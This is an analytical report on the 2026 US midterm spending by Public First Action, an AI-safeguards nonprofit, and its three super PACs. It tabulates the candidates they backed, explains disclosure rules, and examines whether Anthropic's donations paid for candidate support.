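# Candidates Backed by Public First Action in the 2026 US Midterm Elections

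## Public First Action and how US election spending works

Public First Action is a US political nonprofit that campaigns for stronger safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI). The group and three allied political committees spent money in the 2026 midterms, the congressional and state elections held halfway through a president's term, to help Democrats and Republicans who favoured such safeguards. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. A rival network, with money from investors in the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, supported candidates who wanted lighter rules. The two networks spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of one New York primary.

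Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican representative from Utah, founded and lead Public First Action, which they launched in late November 2025. Both already held posts in AI policy. Carson, once Under Secretary of the Army, is co-founder and president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to its *Team* page. Stewart chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, which announced his role in *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Bipartisan Super PAC Network Aims to Put the Brakes on AI*, Carson and Stewart aimed to support candidates who shared their view of regulation and to counter a $100 million spending campaign by the tech industry.

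### The rival network and the quarrel over state laws

That $100 million was the initial funding for Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Like its opponent, it has one arm for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. Its stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or that help China overtake the United States in AI, as quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). WYSU reported that Leading the Future itself had raised more than $75 million by July 2026, while the network's own figure in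 the spring, counting affiliated groups, was above $140 million. It finished the election with a little over $20 million in the bank.

Much of the disagreement is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook because it believes differing state rules slow the industry down. Anthropic and Public First Action oppose preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards of its own, because states have begun to pass AI laws while Congress has passed no general one. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have suspended the states' AI laws, but it failed.

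Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action on 12 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). On 21 July it announced another $20 million, for a total of $40 million, and stated that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

### One nonprofit, three super PACs

Public First Action is the central organisation in the Public First network, which also includes three super PACs, committees that spend money on elections. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson, supports Democrats. Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart, supports Republicans. It registered with federal regulators on 25 November 2025, according to Citation Needed, a tracker of tech-industry political money run by the writer Molly White. Public First PAC, which is bipartisan, registered on 12 December. It has reported no spending on candidates and has instead passed money to the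 other two PACs. In the first quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC received $740,000 from it and Defending Our Values PAC received $300,000, according to filings cited in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

The nonprofit also gives money to its super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists a $1 million payment from Public First Action on 24 February 2026. But most of the money the nonprofit has raised never appears in the super PACs' accounts. In the spring, Carson told Axios that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in hand. The three super PACs together held less than $3 million at the time.

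The sources of the $50 million are mostly unknown. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* gives the group's own total at the end of June and cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. If both statements are right, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the money by then. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company. That may be true of the publicly named donors, but it is hard to reconcile with the group's total. Some of the remaining $60 million could have come from Anthropic employees, but nobody outside the group can check because of the nonprofit's tax status.

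### What a 501(c)(4) may do

Section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code covers "social welfare" organisations. These groups pay no tax on most of their income and must work mainly for the common good. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allows them to make lobbying for new laws their main activity. They can also take part in election campaigns, as long as that is not their primary activity, but they may owe tax on their campaign spending.

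The tax code sets no numerical limit on how much campaigning a 501(c)(4) nonprofit may do. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* found no significant IRS guidance on what "primary" means or how to measure it. The ordinary sense of the word suggests more than half. On that reading, a nonprofit that spent $80 million in a year could put just under $40 million of it into elections, though the IRS may also consider staff time and other resources. Some tax specialists have argued for a ceiling as low as 5 or 10 per cent. The test covers the group's entire tax year, so heavy advertising in October cannot by itself decide the result, and any ruling would come long after the election.

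A 501(c)(4) files a yearly return with the IRS. The public can read the part on campaign activity, but the group does not have to publish its donors' names. The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic announced it.

### What a super PAC may do

Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the law could not limit donations to groups that only spend independently of candidates. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. A super PAC cannot contribute to candidates, but it can raise and spend unlimited amounts. People, companies, unions and other committees can donate to one, as USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* explains, but federal contractors and foreign nationals cannot.

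Super PACs must name their donors in regular reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Those reports show, for instance, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in May 2026. The PAC could use that money to support or oppose candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). However, when a super PAC receives money from a nonprofit, it reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the original source of the funds "is not necessarily disclosed" (Congressional Research Service, *Super PACs in Federal Elections*).

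### Independent expenditures and issue advertisements

Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures, which are paid messages on television, online or by post that meet two tests in the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*.

An independent expenditure must pay for a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, such as "Smith for Congress." A message without such words still counts if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat someone, whatever its author intended. The spender must also not have coordinated the message with a candidate or party. A candidate may not ask for the advertisement or take a material part in decisions about its content, audience or timing, but the spender may draw on anything the campaign has made public, such as its website or a speech. An independent expenditure supporting a candidate is therefore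 not evidence that the candidate requested or wanted the help.

These messages are the best-documented form of US election spending. Groups must report the candidate's name, the office at stake and whether the money supported or opposed that candidate, under rules restated in the FEC's *Reporting Multistate Independent Expenditures and Electioneering Communications* (2018). Once spending reaches $10,000, the group has 48 hours to file. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. A nonprofit that buys such advertisements directly must also report them but discloses less about its donors than a super PAC does.

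An issue advertisement praises or criticises a politician over a policy without asking for a vote. For example, "Thank Senator Jones for protecting children online" is an issue advertisement, but adding "and vote for her on Tuesday" would make it an independent expenditure. Sponsors generally don't have to report issue advertisements to the FEC, unlike independent expenditures.

The one exception is for what the law calls electioneering communications. A group must report a television or radio advertisement that mentions a federal candidate if it runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election and can reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state. Once the group spends more than $10,000 on such advertisements in a year, it has 24 hours to file. *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election*, a notice by the law firm Wiley, sets out these conditions. The rule applies even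 if the advertisement doesn't mention the election. The Alliance for Justice's *Paying for Issue Advocacy Advertisements* (2018) gives the example of a radio spot asking listeners to tell their senator, then up for re-election, to vote against a Supreme Court nominee. The rule doesn't cover advertisements that appear only online or those broadcast before the reporting window opens, which for the November 2026 election was on 4 September.

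This matters for Public First Action because the nonprofit buys advertisements itself. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project supporting Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The first advertisements featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Hawley was not up for election in 2026 and Donalds was running for governor of Florida, so an advertisement thanking either man would have required no report to the FEC. By late October, Citation Needed had counted $23.3 million in independent expenditures for the whole network, and the project was about two-thirds that size. A list of candidates drawn from federal filings alone could therefore miss a large share of the network's activity.

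### Primaries, runoffs and safe seats

Most American elections have at least two rounds. Voters choose each party's nominee in a primary, held between March and September depending on the state. The nominees then compete in the general election, which in 2026 fell on 3 November. In some states, most of them in the South, if no one in the primary reaches a set share of the vote, usually half, the top two candidates compete in a runoff some weeks later. In California, all candidates for Congress run in a single primary, and the top two advance to the general election even if they belong to the same party.

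Many districts lean so heavily towards one party that its nominee is almost certain to win in November. The primary effectively decides who wins these safe seats, and because fewer people vote in primaries, the same amount of money reaches a larger share of the voters. New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is heavily Democratic, and WYSU noted that the Democratic primary there would probably decide who went to Congress.

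The two AI networks accordingly put $50.7 million into primaries, most of it in races where the outcome was in doubt (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). As of late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A group's record in November should therefore be interpreted with some care, since a candidate in a safe seat was likely to win with or without its help.

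### Why a governor's race is missing from federal filings

The FEC regulates only federal campaigns, which are those for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the vice-presidency (FEC, 2004). Candidates for governor and state legislature run under state law, and groups that spend on those races report to a state agency instead. Each state sets its own reporting thresholds, deadlines and level of detail.

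Federal filings sometimes show money going to state-level committees. Leading the Future's report for the first quarter of 2026, for example, shows $3 million going to American Mission Florida, but that committee's own spending would appear in Florida's records. For the Public First network, the most important state is Tennessee, where Senator Marsha Blackburn ran for governor. Although Blackburn was a sitting member of Congress throughout, spending to make her governor would not count as a federal independent expenditure. Readers can look for it at the Tennessee Registry of Election Finance, the agency that Ballotpedia's *State campaign finance agencies* lists for the state.

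## Which candidates the spending records show

Federal filings show that the Public First network spent about $26.4 million on 16 candidates in 14 races in 2026, supporting 13 of them and opposing the other three. Two super PACs did all of this spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $18.5 million to help Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC spent $7.9 million to help Republicans.

The sums below come from *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, two pages of a tracker run by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. They are correct as of 1 December 2026. Super PACs' post-election reports to the FEC were due on 3 December, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political camps around AI. Those reports could correct individual entries in the table but are unlikely to add much, because the PACs already had to report any large purchase within a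 day or two.

| Candidate | Party | Seat | Super PAC | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | House, New York 12th | Jobs and Democracy | Supported | $15.03 million |
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | House, North Carolina 4th | Jobs and Democracy | Supported | $1.62 million |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | House, Texas 35th | Defending Our Values | Supported | $1.49 million |
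| Celeste Maloy | Republican | House, Utah 3rd | Defending Our Values | Supported | $998,739 |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | House, Alabama 2nd | Defending Our Values | Supported | $959,908 |
| Alexandra Mealer | Republican | House, Texas 9th | Defending Our Values | Supported | $904,612 |
| Scott Singer | Republican | House, Florida 25th | Defending Our Values | Supported | $857,426 |
| Kevin Hern | Republican | Senate, Oklahoma | Defending Our Values | Supported | $808,341 |
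| John Cowan | Republican | House, Georgia 11th | Defending Our Values | Supported | $758,576 |
| Daniel Franzese | Republican | House, Florida 25th | Defending Our Values | Opposed | $740,265 |
| Gabe Evans | Republican | House, Colorado 8th | Jobs and Democracy | Opposed | $599,445 |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | House, Ohio 7th | Jobs and Democracy | Supported | $570,204 |
| Colin Allred | Democrat | House, Texas 33rd | Jobs and Democracy | Supported | $399,676 |
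| Bob Brooks | Democrat | House, Pennsylvania 7th | Jobs and Democracy | Supported | $263,250 |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Senate, Nebraska | Defending Our Values | Supported | $262,625 |
| Briscoe Cain | Republican | House, Texas 9th | Defending Our Values | Opposed | $98,042 |

The three candidates the network opposed were each running against someone it wanted to help. Cain faced Mealer in a Republican runoff, and Franzese, a Republican, sought the same Florida seat as Singer. Evans, a sitting Republican, faced the Democrat Manny Rutinel, whom Gage lists among the network's candidates, though no filing records a payment in his support.

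The ranking changes when the network's spending is counted by race rather than by candidate. Its two efforts in Florida's 25th District, both listed in Transformer's *FL House District 25*, total $1.6 million, making that race its third most expensive, just behind Foushee's.

### One candidate and the party split

The network spent 57 per cent of the money on Bores, roughly twenty times the median of about $759,000 for the other 15 candidates in the table.

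Whether Bores's Manhattan primary is counted also determines which party appears to have benefited more. With it included, 70 per cent of the spending helped Democrats and 30 per cent helped Republicans. Without it, the network spent $11.3 million, of which $7.9 million helped Republicans and $3.5 million helped Democrats, a split of about 70 per cent to 30 in the Republicans' favour. The two parties are closer by number of races, with eight on the Republican side and six on the Democratic side.

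### When the money went out

Nearly all of the network's spending went into primaries and runoffs. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a second tracker based on FEC filings, puts the network's spending in general election races with a declared winner at $1.1 million, about 4 per cent of its total.

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* logs the spending filing by filing through 22 June. Defending Our Values PAC reported a $251,000 television purchase for Ricketts on 15 February, almost everything it spent on him. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $150,000 supporting Allred later that month and another $250,000 on digital advertising in May, eleven days before his runoff. It reported its spending on Brooks three days before his primary. A single filing in May covered all the spending for Hern, with $800,000 for television and $8,000 for production. Maloy's total rose from $42,000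 to $796,000 in one day's filings at the start of June.

Jobs and Democracy PAC did most of its spending on Bores in the last two weeks before the primary. The log shows that it had spent $484,000 by early March, $1.9 million by the end of April and about $3 million by the end of May. The total reached $3.95 million on 10 June and $10.8 million on 22 June, the day before the primary. In those last two weeks, the PAC paid for television, digital and newspaper advertisements, digital billboards and a $3,330 mobile billboard truck, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*.

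### How reliable the sums are

One of Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, contains two typical entries, $209,268.79 for a "Digital Buy" and $212,520.26 for a "TV Buy", both paid to Bryson Gillette, a firm in Santa Barbara, California, to support Bores. It also gives the payment dates and a running total for the race, which was $3,904,458.76 after the second purchase.

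Different counts of these reports are close for most candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, found $857,426 for Singer, the same as Transformer. Her figure for Ricketts was $274,485, about $12,000 more than Transformer's. Transformer's figure matches the one from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. PaidForPolitics counts $26.8 million for the whole network through 11 November, about $400,000 more than Transformer. Almost all of that difference is in the totals for Jobs and Democracy PAC. Very little of it can come from spending on Bores, since both trackers round his total to $15.0 million.

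The figure for Bores is the least certain in the table. Sledge found that the two rival networks together spent $21.3 million for or against him. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million of that, which leaves about $13 million for the Public First network, roughly $2 million less than Transformer's figure.

Double counting could explain this difference. Citation Needed's list of June filings has six entries of $294,142 for digital advertising in support of Bores, dated 15 and 17 June, and another five of $114,285, all dated 16 June. Counting each amount once would remove $1.9 million, about the whole difference. But the repeats could also be genuine, because a campaign may buy advertising in equal instalments, and several smaller amounts recur in the list.

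Sataua and PaidForPolitics both support the $15 million figure, but they used the same federal data as Transformer, so any duplicates in that data could have affected all three. The log's total on the eve of the primary fits $13 million somewhat better, because the PAC would have had to report only about $2 million more after 22 June to reach that figure, compared with about $4 million more to reach $15 million. The network probably spent between $13 million and $15 million on Bores. Even at $13 million, he would account for 54 per cent of the total, and Democrats for about two-thirds.

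The PAC has itself described how its reports can mislead. The FEC wrote to it on 1 July with questions about its report for April and May, and Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026) addresses three problems:

- The FEC had raised concerns about late 48-hour reports. The PAC answered that it had tightened its procedures with staff and vendors.
- Someone had donated production work for an advertisement supporting Brooks. The PAC disclosed it in a 24-hour report, but the FEC's filing software left it out of Schedule E, the part of a PAC's regular report that lists independent expenditures.
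- A vendor had refunded a digital advertising purchase in full. The PAC amended its 24-hour report to zero, yet the original amount stayed on Schedule E.

A tracker based on Schedule E would therefore report too little for Brooks and too much for whichever candidate the refunded purchase concerned. Using the 24-hour reports instead would avoid both errors. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its system reads both kinds of report and replaces earlier versions with amended ones. The tracker's figure for Brooks appears to include the donated work, listed in the log at $13,000.

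In an earlier correction, on 7 March, Jobs and Democracy PAC reduced to zero the roughly $1 million it had reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat running in Illinois's 2nd District. Jackson therefore does not belong in the table, though he may still appear in lists compiled from the original filing.

Totals for "pro-safety" spending are also confusing because they include groups outside the Public First network. Gage counts $44.4 million from all super PACs in that category as of 6 November, far more than the network's share. The table excludes what two outside groups spent on advertisements supporting Bores. These groups are You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and teachers' unions.

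### What the other $37 million bought

Public First Action says it spent $63 million, which is $36.6 million more than the filings show for federal candidates. It is unclear whether the $63 million covers the whole network or only the nonprofit, including its gifts to the super PACs. If it covers only the nonprofit, the gap would be close to $40 million. The difference is small because the nonprofit supplied most of the super PACs' money.

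The largest known item is the July project to run issue advertisements for Republicans. If the group spent the full $15 million on it, it would account for about two-fifths of the gap.

Public First Action also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC active in a California House race, and paid a six-figure sum for an issue advertisement about Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. The two super PACs had costs besides candidate spending. By the end of September they had spent $27.8 million in total, about $1.5 million more than their candidate spending through 1 December, though refunded purchases may account for some of the difference.

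PaidForPolitics also lists $4.3 million that the network's super PACs gave to other political committees. This almost exactly equals what Public First PAC passed to its two sister committees, $4.05 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. Those committees then spent it on the candidates in the table, so treating it as part of the missing money would count the same dollars twice.

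After these deductions, roughly $19 million remains. The likely uses are lobbying, polling, staff and further issue advertisements, because a nonprofit of this type has to do work other than campaigning and Anthropic required that its gifts stay out of elections. No public record breaks down the $19 million by purpose, and some of it could have gone to state races.

### Candidates missing from the federal list

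Scott Wiener is the most prominent candidate missing from the spending records. Gage lists him among the network's Democrats, for California's 11th District in San Francisco, but neither super PAC reported spending anything on him. His link to the network is the $500,000 that Public First Action gave to Abundant Future, whose backers include Larsen and the investor Garry Tan. According to the log, which cites Punchbowl News, Abundant Future had spent $621,000 by mid-May opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals.

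It is reasonable to say that the network helped Wiener, but only indirectly. A super PAC may mix money from many donors, and the filings do not show which donor's money paid for which advertisement. Listing $500,000 beside Wiener's name in the table would therefore overstate what the records show.

Rutinel has a stronger claim to inclusion, because the $599,445 that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent against Evans almost certainly helped him more than anyone else. Whether he counts as "backed" depends on whether the term includes candidates whose opponents the network attacked.

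The first advertisements of the $15 million project featured two Republican senators who were on the ballot in 2026, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida. Neither is listed in the network's independent expenditures.

Two candidates in state races are publicly known to have received help. The log lists Blackburn as endorsed by Public First, and the July project featured Representative Byron Donalds while he was running for governor of Florida. Both were members of Congress known for their positions on AI, and the known help for both was issue advertising. The log also covers state election filings in Texas and Illinois, but not in Tennessee or Florida. Up to 22 June, it has no entry for the Public First network in a state race in Texas or Illinois, though it records spending there by Meta.

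These borderline cases make it impossible to reconcile the table with Bloomberg's count of 17 congressional candidates, because more than one list fits that number. Adding Wiener to the 16 names in the table gives 17, but that total includes three people the network opposed. Adding Rutinel, Wiener, Cotton and Moody to the 13 supported candidates also gives 17, but that includes two people the network only praised in issue advertisements.

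### Far fewer races than planned

In February, Public First Action planned to support 30 to 50 candidates. By July, Carson had raised the target, telling CNBC that the group would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

The group had backed candidates in 11 races at that point. This matches the table, where 11 of the 14 races had drawn spending by the end of June. Spending came later in Marques's race in Alabama, Singer's in Florida and the contest against Evans in Colorado. Federal records show that the network reached about a quarter of Carson's July target and supported less than half the lowest number of candidates in the February plan.

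A more generous count, which adds Rutinel, Wiener, Cotton, Moody, Blackburn and Donalds to the 13 supported candidates, gives 19 people, still 11 short of even 30. Carson may also have meant to include state races and issue advertisements. The true number could then be higher, because the July project had room for many more politicians than the four in its first advertisements.

The cost of the New York primary helps explain why the network backed fewer candidates than it announced in February. The $15 million spent there would have paid for about twenty more candidates at the median sum for the others, enough to reach the announced range. Money was probably not the only constraint, though, since the group's stated spending of $63 million is well below the $80 million it claimed to have raised by the end of June, as Axios reported.

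### What the filings cannot show

A filing lists the candidate, the sum, the vendor and the type of advertisement, but not the advertisement's text. The June report on Bores, for example, records a "Digital Buy" of $209,268.79 but not the websites that carried it or the voters it was meant to reach. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) gave similarly little detail about an $18,000 production payment in April, in the week it began advertising for Poindexter. Groups do not have to explain on the forms why they chose a candidate, so the filings cannot establish whether the network picked Foushee or Maloy for their records on AI, their chances of winning or some other reason.

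The log's compilers call their figures "a floor, not a ceiling" because nonprofit spending can take months to appear and some states publish it only in bulk. That description is reasonable for the network's overall spending but less reliable for individual candidates such as Bores, whose total duplicate entries may have inflated.

Public First Action's 2026 tax return, which is not due until 2027, should give a total for its political spending but will not list that spending by date and candidate, as super PAC filings do. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* argues that corporate spending on the 2026 elections was certainly higher than FEC disclosures show, because nonprofits of this kind can conceal their funders. For nearly every candidate in the table, FEC records trace the Public First network's spending to the same donor, Public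 First Action, but do not show who gave the nonprofit that money.

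## Whether Anthropic's donation paid for candidate support

Anthropic says that none of its $40 million could be used to help elect anyone, and no public evidence contradicts this. But the network's super PACs got most of their money from Public First Action, which doesn't publish its accounts or name its donors. Several Anthropic employees gave their own money to the super PACs, and some of that money paid for candidate support.

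### What Anthropic said, and when

On 12 February 2026, Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters, citing a company statement, that Anthropic "will spend $20 million to back U.S. political candidates" who favoured AI regulation. The headline of Birnbaum's Bloomberg story that day, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, made a similar claim, but the story itself said the money was going to a group that backed candidates.

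Anthropic's statement fits Birnbaum's wording better. Anthropic wrote that it was giving the money to a nonprofit that would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and work with people of any party who shared its priorities. The statement did not mention super PACs, advertisements for candidates or any limit on how Public First Action could use the money. Anthropic did complain that few organised efforts existed to "help mobilize people and politicians" who understood the stakes, which sounded electoral. Public First Action also announced advertisements for Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts the same day, so reporters had some reason to connect the gift with candidates.

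The limit became public two months later, in mid-April, when a company spokesperson said that "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer had asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political donations by federal contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the many articles, including Transformer's own, that assumed the money would pay for campaigns.

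Public First Action's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not tell Transformer what share of contributions the group could use in elections. He also did not say whether the nearly $50 million that Carson claimed in February was in the nonprofit or the super PACs.

Anthropic put a broader limit in writing in July, when it announced the second gift. It stated that both donations "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether for federal, state or local office. The April wording covered only federal elections, so it would have allowed the nonprofit to spend the first $20 million on a governor's race. Anthropic has not explained the difference. The spokesperson may have described only the part of the limit that answered Transformer's question, since the contractor ban applies only to federal elections. Press coverage changed after the announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic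 to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called the recipient a "lobbying organization", and Axios (2026) reported the limit on both gifts.

Anthropic has not published either gift agreement, so the only evidence that the first donation carried the limit from the start is the company's own statement. The contractor ban makes the claim plausible. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, written before the donation. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the newspaper that a contractor would still break the law if it earmarked money for a super PAC and sent it through a nonprofit, but that the FEC tends to overlook such violations. Penalties can also be small. The commission fined one contractor $56,000 over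 a $300,000 donation to a super PAC. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to restrict the gift in February, although weak enforcement made that reason less pressing.

### From donors to the super PACs

Most of the money for the network's candidate advertisements went from donors to Public First Action, and then to a super PAC that bought the advertising. Some money also passed through Public First PAC. The table shows what each super PAC had received by 30 September, according to Transformer's tracker pages for Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values PAC and Public First PAC.

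| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC | From named individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $237,000 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $300,000 | $161,000 |
| Public First PAC | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | none | $3.91 million |

The tracker lists the $15.4 million as two entries, $12.75 million and $2.65 million, under slightly different versions of the nonprofit's name. The total is 74 per cent of what Jobs and Democracy PAC raised. About $1 million of the PAC's receipts doesn't match any donor on Transformer's list and might be refunds from advertising vendors.

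Public First Action gave the three super PACs $24.3 million, which was 82 per cent of the about $29.7 million they took in, excluding transfers between them. These totals are not final, because the post-election reports cover 15 October to 23 November, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026).

If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms, all $24.3 million came from other donors. The nonprofit had enough money from them, since Anthropic had supplied only about a quarter of the $80 million total that Axios reported in June. Even in April, when the super PACs had received far less, at least $30 million of the nonprofit's cash must have come from other donors.

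Transformer suggested in April that the network might prove a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money to spend on campaigns. The super PACs had spent only $3.48 million at that point. Contrary to that suggestion, other donors later gave them enough to pay for a much larger campaign.

### What Anthropic's employees gave

The contractor ban applies to a company but not to its employees. Six Anthropic employees, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the super PACs under their own names. The table lists everyone who gave the three super PACs at least $50,000 in total by 30 September.

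| Donor | Employer | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1 million |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1 million |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |

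Anthropic's staff gave about $3.4 million, or 11 per cent of the super PACs' outside income, including $5,000 from a sixth employee, Adam Jermyn. This money is separate from the company's $40 million. News reports sometimes attribute employees' donations to their employer. The Washington Examiner, for instance, listed a $5,000 donation to Public First PAC as coming from OpenAI, but the donor was Dillon Bowen, who works there.

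Nearly all the employees' money went to Public First PAC. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the PAC started April with about $446,000. By the end of June it had received $3.15 million from Anthropic employees and $255,000 from other people, and had passed $3.3 million to other committees. The starting balance and the other donors' gifts total only $701,000, so at least $2.6 million of the money passed on must have come from Anthropic employees.

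All of the employees' money appears to have gone to Jobs and Democracy PAC, because Defending Our Values PAC received nothing from Public First PAC after March. The timing also links the gifts to Alex Bores's race. Lofgren, Leike, Joseph and Kravec gave a combined $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then buying most of its advertising for Bores. Jobs and Democracy PAC had only $670,000 left by the end of September, so it must have spent most of the employees' money.

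The $3.4 million is a minimum for what Anthropic's staff contributed to the network, because they may also have given to the nonprofit.

### How a restricted gift can free other money

Public First Action could comply fully with Anthropic's terms and still run more campaign advertising because of the gift, since the gift could cover other expenses and free up other money for ads.

Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million from donors who set no conditions, and plans to spend $7 million on public education and $3 million on elections. A company then gives it $3 million for education only. The nonprofit could add the gift to its education budget, which would rise to $10 million while election spending stayed at $3 million. Or it could keep the education budget at $7 million, use the gift to cover $3 million of that, and move the $3 million it saved into elections, doubling election spending to $6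 million. Either way, the company's money would pay only for education, so an audit would find no breach of the gift's condition.

The gift would also raise the legal limit on the nonprofit's campaign spending. If that limit is half of its budget, the nonprofit in the example could spend just under $5 million on elections without the gift and just under $6.5 million with it. Its $6 million plan would therefore be legal only because of the gift.

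To show that Anthropic's money freed other funds for candidate support, an investigator would need Public First Action's budgets from before and after each donation. The budgets would have to show that Anthropic's money paid for an education programme that other donors were due to fund, and that payments to the super PACs then rose by a matching amount. The nonprofit's tax return will not contain that comparison. An outright breach of the terms would be simpler to prove, since bank records would show restricted money going to a super PAC, but no one has produced such records.

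The investigator would also have to show that the group was short of unrestricted money, because otherwise it could have bought the same campaign advertising without Anthropic's money. The available figures suggest it was not short. Other donors had given about $60 million by the end of June, roughly two and a half times what the nonprofit had passed to its super PACs by the end of September. That $60 million would have covered nearly all of the $63 million the group says it spent in total, and the payments to the super PACs would still have been less than half of its budget. So the group could probably have run much the same election campaign without either gift.

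That conclusion depends on the group's own fundraising figures, which may include money given directly to the super PACs. It also leaves out how the donation may have affected people's decisions. Carson and Stewart may have been more willing to spend other donors' money on elections because they had Anthropic's $20 million for everything else. Transformer also suggested that the belief that Anthropic was paying for campaigns made the network look like a credible opponent to Leading the Future and may have attracted more donors. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, but its organisers attributed this to a backlash against the rival network's spending.

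### Advertisements that praise a politician

Anthropic has not said what it counts as influencing an election, so it is unclear whether the limit covers issue advertisements. According to Transformer, Public First Action ran one in the spring that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Gottheimer's House seat was up for election in November. In Transformer's view, the advertisement did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, because it did not directly tell viewers how to vote.

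Under a narrow legal reading, telling voters that their state needs more leaders like their congressman counts as public education, and Anthropic's money could have paid for it. In the ordinary sense of the words, though, it is an attempt to help him, and the July terms would seem to rule it out. The choice of reading affects much of the nonprofit's work, including its $15 million project to praise Republicans.

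Birnbaum reported that the nonprofit, not a super PAC, was launching the February ad campaign for Blackburn. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* page lists the nonprofit as a filer of electioneering communications. If Anthropic's own money helped any politician, it most likely paid for advertisements like these. Neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit has said which donors paid for them.

### The dispute over undisclosed donors

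Critics call groups such as Public First Action "dark money" organisations because they can spend on elections without naming their donors. Transformer made this criticism in April in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. By then, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer reasoned that all of that money had come from people who chose to stay anonymous, since Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. By the end of September, the same reasoning applied to $24.3 million in transfers.

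Transformer mainly criticized Public First Action for inconsistency, since the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action was also the only AI-focused 501(c)(4) sending money to super PACs at the time. Leading the Future, by contrast, named all of its donors. Transformer noted that Leading the Future's network also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, but did not consider it the network's main tool for influencing elections.

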